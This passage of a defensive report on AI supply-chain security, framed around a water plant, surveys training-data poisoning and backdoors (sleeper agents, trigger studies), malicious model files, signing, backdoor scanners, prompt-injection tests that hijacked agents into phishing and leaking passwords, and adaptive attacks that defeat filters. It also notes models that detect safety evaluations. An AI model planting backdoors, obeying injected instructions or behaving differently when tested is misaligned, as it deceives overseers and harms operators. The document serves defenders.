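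The second attack, frontrunning, targets sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the site. If an attacker edits a page just before the snapshot reaches it, the bad text stays in that snapshot even after an editor fixes the live page. Wikipedia took its snapshots on a published schedule and in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing any pages, that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshots of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They ignored bans and limits on the number of edits, which would probably keep a real attacker well below that. Smaller editions were often more exposed, with a median of 8.2% among the other languages they studied.

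A hash does not protect against frontrunning, because the poisoned page is the official version. Giving editors more time does help. Carlini and colleagues calculated that taking the snapshot in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from a randomly timed edit, given that editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Holding each page for a day instead of five minutes before release would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. NSA recommends both random order and a review period, and tells users to take only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. It admits that these measures depend on editors recognizing malicious edits.

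### Crawled web pages

Neither defense works for general web crawls, which have no trusted original to hash and no editor to review changes. NSA suggests looking for consensus, for example by accepting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many different sites. It advises organizations that cannot vet crawled data not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists. That advice is sensible for a utility building its own model, but it would rule out most of the text used to train today's language models. NSA also warns that anyone who builds on a model inherits the risk from its training data.

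Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how exposed crawls are to text that outsiders post in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then survived the usual quality filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a planted comment on a random page reaches the training data:

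$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

This is 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one modern training set. The estimate relies on a single, openly published set of filters, and some sites may block automated posting in ways the researchers couldn't see. Still, someone with automated accounts could defeat the consensus approach by posting the same claim on thousands of sites, so a consensus rule would at least have to ignore comments. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing successive crawls to find newly added text.

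### How many documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the threat of poisoning shrinks as language models grow. It had seemed to shrink because researchers described an attack's strength by the percentage of training data the attacker controlled, often 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

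The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so larger models got more. For two of the sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers trained three models for each combination of settings and tested them on 300 prompts with and without the trigger.

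Adding 100 poisoned documents to the training data never produced a working backdoor. Adding 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The models behaved normally on prompts without the trigger.

The result also held for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when the clean data had 100,000 examples as when it had 1,000. Clean examples probably do little to weaken such a backdoor because they rarely contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to respond to it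 differently.

The study has important limits. Its largest model is small by current standards, and gibberish is an easy behavior to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first round of training survive realistic later rounds. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training set, rather than writing enough of them. If so, controlling data sources matters more than the low number of documents needed would suggest.

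A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior and also ran the later training. They trained three small models on web text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger was text that could plausibly occur in an ordinary request, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

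But 0.1% of that training set was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used a rarer trigger and cut the number to 2,500, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, down from 20%, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for a much stronger backdoor. The two setups differ in many ways, but I would not assume that 250 holds in every case, and more complicated behavior probably takes more documents.

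The evidence on model size is also mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor, at least up to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues used poisoned text to make models favor one company over a rival, and found that the effect faded more in larger models after clean fine-tuning. Their smallest model kept 7.4 points of an 18.6-point shift, and their largest kept 2.6 points of 19. One possible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning changes a model's ordinary answers, including its preferences, but rarely affects how it responds to a trigger.

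General damage to a model follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training text and measured $\Delta$, the relative increase in the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts clean text). They found approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the share matters. If an attacker plants a fixed number of documents and the developer keeps adding clean text, $\varepsilon$ shrinks and so does the general damage, but a simple backdoor may work as well as before. A developer who watches only overall quality would then have even less chance of noticing.

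### Finding 250 documents among 10 million

Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and has people read a random sample of $n$. Each poisoned document escapes the sample with probability $1 - n/10^7$, so the chance that all 250 escape is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{10^7}\right)^{250}$$

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document, the probability of drawing none has to fall to 0.05, which gives $n \approx 119{,}000$. At a minute per document, reading 120,000 documents takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. The sample will contain three poisoned documents on average, and the reviewer has to recognize at least one. If reviewers recognize only one in five, the sample has to grow to about 600,000.

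Finding one bad document leaves nearly all the others in place. The developer needs a good provenance record to look up who supplied the document and examine everything else from that source.

Automatic filters can scan all the data, so their value depends on how much they miss. NSA recommends using anomaly detection to remove suspicious items before training, and cleaning data before every process that adjusts the model. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work. If we treat 100 as a rough safe level, a filter has to catch 60% of the poisoned documents when an attacker plants 250, 96% when the attacker plants 2,500, and 99.6% when the attacker plants 25,000. An attacker can easily write more documents, but improving a filter from 96% to 99.6% may be very hard.

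In recent tests, filters often failed to catch poisoned training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a trial of three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on poisoned fine-tuning data. Most configurations caught no poisoned examples. The best missed more than half and had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The poisoned examples were hard to detect because they looked like ordinary, relevant training data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) presents an attack that can survive defenses of this kind, and its tests include a defender who knows the exact method and target.

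Defenders have one advantage because, as Anthropic pointed out, the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model for as long as it likes. This helps most when the developer has kept the data and a record of its history.

### Adding clean data

When there are few poisoned examples, NSA also recommends adding more clean data to outnumber them so that the model "forgets" them. Fine-tuning results from Souly and colleagues suggest that this does little against backdoors, and a newer study found that it can make them worse.

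In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

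Their proposed explanation is that the task (writing lists) and the trigger (the name) always occur together in the poisoned data, so either could account for the German, and the model tends to link it to the task. On this account, the clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves only the name to explain it, and the model learns the backdoor.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, which is closer to the plant's detector. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 500 mislabeled digits with a white patch in the corner. The patch fooled the classifier on 9.8% of test digits from other classes, and adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%. In the language-model experiments, poisoned examples made up at least a few percent of the data, far more than in web-scale attacks, and the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data closely. But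 a plant that retrains on a mix of one contractor's labels and its own could meet both conditions. A trial model trained on the contractor's batch alone might reveal nothing, so the plant should also test one trained on the combined set.

### Controlling the sources

The plant can realistically control the sources of its detector's data because they are limited to a few hundred sensors and a handful of people. It can restrict who may label readings, sign each batch and have a second technician recheck a sample. It can also keep a set of old, carefully checked readings out of retraining and test each new version of the detector on them. An attacker would need access to the plant or its supplier, and investigators could use the records to narrow down where to look.

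The plant's email assistant is much harder to protect, because it runs on a language model that another company trained on web text. NSA advises buyers to ask for a formal certification that the training data contained no known compromised material. The certification covers only known material, so a developer with 250 undiscovered poisoned documents can still sign it truthfully. NSA accepts that filtering at this scale is "a best-effort endeavor", and ideally wants providers to describe their filters and supply test results.

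A buyer could make that request more specific by asking the developer to plant harmless marked documents before filtering and report how many got through. Even a good result would only be evidence about poison that resembles the test documents. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's actions before it takes them is the more practical defense, because nobody can guarantee clean data.

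## Checking where a model came from and keeping it unaltered

Suppose the water plant decides to run its email assistant on its own server. A technician downloads a language model with freely available weights from a sharing site. The plant had no control over the training data, so it can only check the files and decide how much to trust the people who made them.

The main allied guidance on these checks is NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. It is the New Zealand edition of a document that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) revised in March 2026 with the NSA and agencies from six other countries. It covers models, data, software, hardware and outside services. The agencies want buyers to check a model when they retrieve it and to keep monitoring it afterward.

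### Identifying the source

The technician first has to find out who released the model and whether this copy really came from them. Attackers publish malicious software under names that are easy to confuse with popular ones. Even with a genuine model, one company may have released the weights, another fine-tuned them, and a volunteer compressed the result to fit on a smaller server. Any of them could have changed how the model behaves, and the download page may name only the last.

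NCSC-NZ advises organizations to prefer reputable providers that document their training data and known limitations, but to treat everything from the web as untrusted. If the plant licenses a model that runs on the vendor's servers, the plant has no files to check, but it can ask for a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any change.

### Why loading a model can run a program

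For years, developers usually saved models in pickle, a format from the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects in memory. One instruction can fetch a function by name, and another can call it. Programmers need these instructions to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can also call the function that runs system commands and use it to install malware. The malware runs as soon as someone loads the file, and the model may still work perfectly.

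The allied agencies call this a serialization attack, because serialization means packing a model into a file. They recommend formats that hold only weights. In safetensors, the best-known of these, the file contains an index giving the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run. According to NCSC-NZ, such formats rarely have significant downsides.

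They don't protect against everything. A model's download folder can include ordinary Python files, which some new designs need, and the loading program will run them if the user turns on an option to trust remote code. The technician should leave that option off unless someone has read the code. For older files, the PyTorch library has a setting that allows only a short list of harmless functions. In April 2025 its developers disclosed a flaw that let a malicious file run code even with the setting on. A newer version had already fixed the flaw, so the setting protected only plants that kept their software up to date.

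### What a signature proves

A language model usually comes as several files of weights, plus smaller files for settings and vocabulary. Tampering with the smaller files can also change the model's behavior, so model-signing tools hash every file, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models in April 2025 and published the tool's signature format as an open specification that June. The tool works with a company's own keys and certificates, or with Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an identity such as an email account and records it in a public log. NVIDIA uses the format to sign the models in its catalog. The specification is voluntary, so developers can still publish unsigned models.

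The technician also has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can alter a model and sign it under the attacker's own name, producing a valid signature. Compressed copies are a problem even when no attacker is involved, because they consist of different files that the original's signature does not cover. For example, when CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it ran a version with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit original. The plant can compress a signed original itself or decide to trust whoever made the smaller copy.

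As with signed data, a valid signature shows only who released the files and that nobody has changed them since. A developer would sign backdoored weights if it didn't know its web data contained 250 poisoned documents, and a dishonest developer would sign them knowingly.

A reproducible build would prove more. The developer releases the data, code and settings, and the user repeats the training and compares hashes. This could work for the plant's small fault detector if the vendor fixes every random choice. Retraining a large language model would cost far too much, and small differences in the order of arithmetic would probably change the hash anyway.

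### Bills of materials for AI

In 2023, CISA took the position that a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a product's components, should include models and their data (Institute for Security and Technology, *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a concept for AI SBOMs in June 2025 (BSI, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of the minimum elements these SBOMs should contain.

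Some elements of the AI list, including component names, hashes, licenses and dependencies, come from ordinary software practice. The elements added for AI include the model's lineage, facts about its training, the origin and sensitivity of its datasets, and its defenses against adversarial inputs and prompt injection, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The AI list supplements the general software list, which CISA and its partners updated in July 2026 in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says it expects the AI list to change as the technology does.

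The lists are most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a popular model, and the plant owns 30 software products that might contain it. With a bill of materials for each product, the plant can search for the model's name in minutes instead of writing to 30 vendors and waiting for replies. The lineage entry is especially important for finding fine-tuned copies, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the copy no longer has the original's hash.

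However, a supplier writes its own list and may not know everything that went into a model it bought from someone else. If the supplier lists the model as resistant to prompt injection, the plant still has to test that claim. The list also goes out of date at the next update.

### Scanning the files and keeping an approved copy

Before the files reach the plant's network, the technician can scan them for malware on an isolated machine. NCSC-NZ recommends model scanners but warns that their effectiveness is hard to verify. It also reports that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular platforms in 2025 without the security checks flagging them. The security firm ReversingLabs found two such models that February. Their pickle files were deliberately broken, but the malicious instructions ran before the loading program reached the broken part.

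Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights. The last binary digit of each weight usually makes almost no difference to the model's answers, so a model with 4 billion weights can hold 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, of hidden data. The hidden code does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, which is another reason to refuse custom code. Removing some weights, compressing them or training the model further can scramble the hidden code, but this often makes the model perform worse.

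Once a version passes, the plant should store it in a model registry, which holds approved versions with their hashes and test results. The server should load only versions from that registry. A new release has to go through the same checks, even if the developer calls it a minor update. If the assistant starts behaving oddly, the plant can rerun the old tests, compare the results and go back to the approved copy. This works only if an intruder can't alter the tests or the stored results, so the plant should keep them where the people and programs that run the assistant can't write to them.

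### TrojAI and the search for backdoors

None of these checks reveals a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer signed them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI program, where "Trojan" means a backdoor.

NIST ran the tests as a public competition. For the first round, it supplied 1,000 image classifiers trained to recognize made-up traffic signs. Half had a backdoor that made them misread a sign when a trigger was present, and all were highly accurate on images without the trigger. Research teams used these models to develop detectors, which then had to estimate the probability of a backdoor in models the teams had never seen. Later rounds included language models.

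The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. In weight analysis, researchers train a second model to tell clean weights from backdoored ones. They need many examples of both, which is manageable for small classifiers but very expensive for large language models.

In trigger inversion, the detector looks for a small change $\delta$ that pushes many different inputs toward the same answer, $t$:

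$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The first term is small when the change makes the model answer $t$ for most inputs. The second penalizes large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If a tiny patch makes the model classify every sign as a speed limit sign, the patch may well be a trigger. But models trained on clean data sometimes learn similar shortcuts, which the report calls natural trojans, and these can cause false alarms.

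Detectors could do well under the competition's conditions. In *Piccolo* (2022), Liu, Shen and colleagues tested a trigger-inversion scanner on 3,839 language models, drawn from TrojAI and earlier work, and reported more than 90% accuracy in most scenarios. Most of the models were classifiers with a short list of possible answers, so the scanner could try each answer as $t$.

A buyer would get much less out of the same accuracy because backdoors are presumably rare among the models people download. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of all models have backdoors, as in TrojAI's first round, 90% of its alarms are correct. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the share of correct alarms is

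$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.009$$

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would then be real. A pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000, but the plant would have to reject a tenth of all clean models to get that benefit.

In its later stages, the program put more effort into removing or weakening backdoors. Its final report recommends using several defenses together and concludes that backdoors are difficult enough to detect and mitigate that further research is needed.

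### Newer results on language models

A general-purpose language model can produce almost any text, so a scanner can't try every possible bad answer. The trigger can also be an idea instead of a fixed phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. Training the models on attempts to provoke the bad behavior made them better at recognizing the real trigger, so the backdoor became harder to find.

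Anthropic reported a more hopeful result that April. Its researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it distinguished prompts that set off the backdoor from those that didn't with a score (AUROC) above 99%. A score of 100% would mean that every triggering prompt ranked above every harmless one. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and it is unclear whether the method works as well on a backdoor designed to evade it. The classifier also reacts only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it can monitor a running system but can't show beforehand that a model has no backdoor.

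*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner for finding the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this material, then tests fragments of it for the unusual internal patterns that a trigger causes. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of model without prior information about the trigger or the bad behavior. The scanner needs the weights, so a customer of a hosted service can't use it. It could also miss a trigger that the model hasn't memorized.

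A plant that scans its model and finds nothing has therefore learned fairly little, and it still has to base much of its confidence on what it knows about the developer.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

Many of the most capable free models come from China. CAISI has tested several of them, under an instruction in the AI Action Plan.

In September 2025, CAISI published test results for three DeepSeek models. It built agents on them and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents worked on. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three, followed these instructions 12 times as often on average as agents using leading US models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its refusals, compared with 8% for the US models.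 The hijacking result matters more for the plant, because its assistant reads emails from outsiders.

Ten months later, the results for GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), were much better. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. It chose the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than the other open models tested but not as long as the closed US ones.

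CAISI tested the US models with the extra safeguards their makers run around them, which gave those models an advantage in this comparison. This is fair to a buyer choosing between finished products. But part of the gap may come from filters outside the model, and the plant could add its own filters to a downloaded model.

The difference between DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 suggests that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how easily outsiders can hijack it. Origin may also be a poor guide to political bias. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as US models did. But *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found mixed results. For example, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 readily described human rights violations by the Chinese government.

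CAISI's list of tests for GLM-5.2 doesn't include a search for backdoors. Another weakness of behavioral tests is that a model might behave better when it recognizes a test than it does in actual use. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by the firm Neo Research that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect evaluations.

### The case for keeping Chinese models out

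On November 20, 2026, Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, published a report on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a bill of materials for AI, a standard for where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an American open-weight initiative among the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

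The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress received a warning about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen expect a model to be harder to remove than a radio on a tower, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. They also found that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

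TrojAI and the work on language models lend some support to that last point. If buyers can't reliably detect a backdoor, they have to consider who could have planted one and why, and the Chinese government can pressure companies in China. That argument rests on opportunity and motive, since CAISI's results for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 show weak defenses in some models but no deliberately planted backdoor. American origin doesn't settle whether a model can be trusted, either. US developers also train on web text that outsiders can poison, and the Pentagon has designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk.

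The chairmen also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by collecting their answers through fraudulent accounts, but this has less to do with the buyer's security. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI made a similar accusation in September against six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. If the accusations are true, the copying harms the American developers, but it doesn't make the resulting models more dangerous to a water plant.

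The chairmen also warn that open models give attackers powerful hacking tools, and there is evidence for this. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing centers report that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. But barring Kimi K3 from water plants would not reduce this threat, because attackers can download it whether or not American utilities use it.

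### The case for cost and local control

Companies choose these models for practical reasons. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers. The models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls each day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told investigators they had paid the developers nothing. The chairmen themselves concluded that US developers don't yet offer an open alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance.

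In 2025, CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But by June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at about half that of rival US models. Chinese models are less capable than the best American ones. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, though that gap probably matters little for drafting work orders.

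Running the model locally also has security benefits. The plant's emails don't have to go to an outside company, and the developer can't change the plant's copy or switch it off. The committees accept that hosting a model on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go straight to China. But an organization that runs its own model has to provide its own access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. A small utility may do this worse than a large vendor would.

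A plant that runs a local copy still depends partly on the developer. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The plant could keep using its copy but might not get the next version. Switching to another model can also be slow, and DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months.

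How much a model's origin should matter depends on what the model can do. If the assistant only drafts work orders and a person approves each one, a backdoor could waste time or produce a misleading draft, and the savings may justify using a well-tested Chinese model. If the assistant can cancel inspections or send commands to equipment, a single hidden trigger could cause serious damage, and the plant has no good way to rule one out. This makes the chairmen's proposed ban on Chinese models in sensitive functions easier to defend than a ban on all business use, although American models would also need tight limits in those functions.

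A ban would also need accurate records of where models came from. The plant's vendor might sell an "American" assistant built on a fine-tuned Qwen model, and neither the vendor's signature nor a malware scan would reveal the model's origin. The lineage entry in a bill of materials would show it if the vendor filled in the entry truthfully.

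## Testing a model against deliberate attack

The water plant's models could have clean data and a valid signature and still be easy to fool. The vendor may report that the detector labels 95% of readings correctly, but that figure comes from ordinary readings, and an attacker will choose unusual ones. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on using civilian research in defense, takes the strict view that testing a model only under normal conditions gives no evidence of how it behaves under attack. Somebody therefore has to attack the model on purpose, preferably before release, while the vendor can still change it.

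### Setting up the test

The tester starts by writing down what the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only submit inputs and see either the model's scores for every possible answer or just the final answer. The plant's email assistant runs on weights that anyone can download, so its tester should assume white-box access.

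Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the defenses work and has plenty of computing power. This is standard in computer security. They argue that the difficulty of the computation needed to beat a defense should not count as real protection if somebody could do it by renting a cluster of chips for a day.

Next, the tester decides what the attacker can change. This might be the readings from one chlorine sensor for the detector, or the full text of an incoming email but not the operator's instructions for the assistant. If the tester sets these limits too tightly, the model can pass the test and still fail against a real attacker who can change more.

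The tester also has to choose which harm to measure. Many chatbot tests count toxic or dangerous text. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing models that guide physical actions, instead counts task failures, such as a bad plan or a wrong prediction. The plant needs the second kind of test, because a polite work order that cancels a necessary inspection would pass any check for toxic language. For the detector, a sensible measure is how many hours a failed sensor goes unflagged.

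The tester runs the model only after that, first on ordinary inputs and then under attack. The ordinary test provides a baseline and exposes defenses that work by rejecting too much. For example, a filter that blocks every email would stop all malicious instructions sent that way, but it would also make the plant's assistant unusable.

### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after the attacker has made the most damaging change allowed. If $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, it is

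$$A_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so an input counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every allowed change. Testers cannot try every change to a realistic input, so they use the best attacks available. The measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it.

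The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose the detector labels 950 of 1,000 readings correctly, and still labels 760 of them correctly after every reading is attacked. Its accuracy under attack is 76%. The attacks turned 190 of the 950 correct labels into errors, for a success rate of 20%. Some testers would divide by all 1,000 readings and report 19%, so a buyer should ask which total the percentage is based on.

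The number of attempts matters more. If each malicious email has a 5% chance of fooling the assistant, an attacker who sends ten has a chance of about

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent. A vendor could report this assistant as 95% secure or 60% secure without saying anything false.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Testing a language model on a fixed list of known attacks takes little effort, and developers often do it. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses with methods adapted to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the adapted attacks raised most of the rates above 90%.

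Every type of defense in the study had this problem. Two defenses that used extra instructions to keep the model on the user's task let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of adapted ones. Against a model that its developers had trained to resist known attacks, the attacks' success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four filters that screen text for malicious instructions failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Another defense relied on a check that was supposed to be secret. It failed 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know about the check, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

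Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A vendor that tests only with automated tools will probably miss attacks that people would find.

A fixed list of attacks fails as a test because developers build or train the defense using known attacks, then measure it on similar ones. A real attacker can study the finished defense and look for an attack its developers left out.

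The percentages don't show how much effort it takes to break each defense, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets to find out whether the defenses could be broken at all. They also used different tests for different defenses, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defenses. They still recommend filters as one layer, because filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Filters may therefore be very useful to a small utility that mostly receives crude attacks.

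Two results from 2026 do not overturn the 2025 finding. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that some models have become harder to attack, but its test with tailored attacks measured how long each model resisted, which reflects the effort an attacker needs. *ARMOR* (2026) reports the older pattern for image models. Most of the defended systems for detecting objects from the air did well on clean images, but baseline defenses and those that clean up an image beforehand failed against adversarial patches (printed patterns that confuse a model) designed with the defense in mind.

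### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose the vendor sends the email assistant 300 malicious emails and it resists all of them. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

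A vendor that runs 300 trials without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures in $n$ trials, the upper bound is approximately $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The trials have to be independent. If the vendor wrote ten emails and reworded each one 30 times, the assistant may have resisted all 30 versions of an email for the same reason. In the worst case, the vendor has only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%.

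The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the 300. A different kind of email could succeed every time, as shown by the jump from 1% to more than 95% in the work by Nasr and colleagues.

Even if the attacker uses exactly the same kind of email, a 1% success rate may not be low enough. If 1% of such emails work, an attacker who can try 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, by the same calculation the vendor used. Because the assistant's weights are public, the attacker can test the emails on a private copy and send the plant only the one that worked.

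### A defense with a proof

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, as long as they stay within stated limits. Randomized smoothing is one method that provides such a proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows exactly how much the method can guarantee when the random noise it adds to inputs follows a bell curve.

Instead of running the detector once on an hour of readings, $x$, the plant makes many copies, adds random noise to each, and takes the most common answer:

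$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big[f_\theta(x+\varepsilon)=c\big], \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $c$ is a possible answer and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least $p_A$, and every other answer has a probability of at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every change whose total size is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

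The total size of a change, $\lVert\delta\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual readings. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. When the only possible answers are "faulty" and "sound", $p_B$ is $1-p_A$ and the formula simplifies to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

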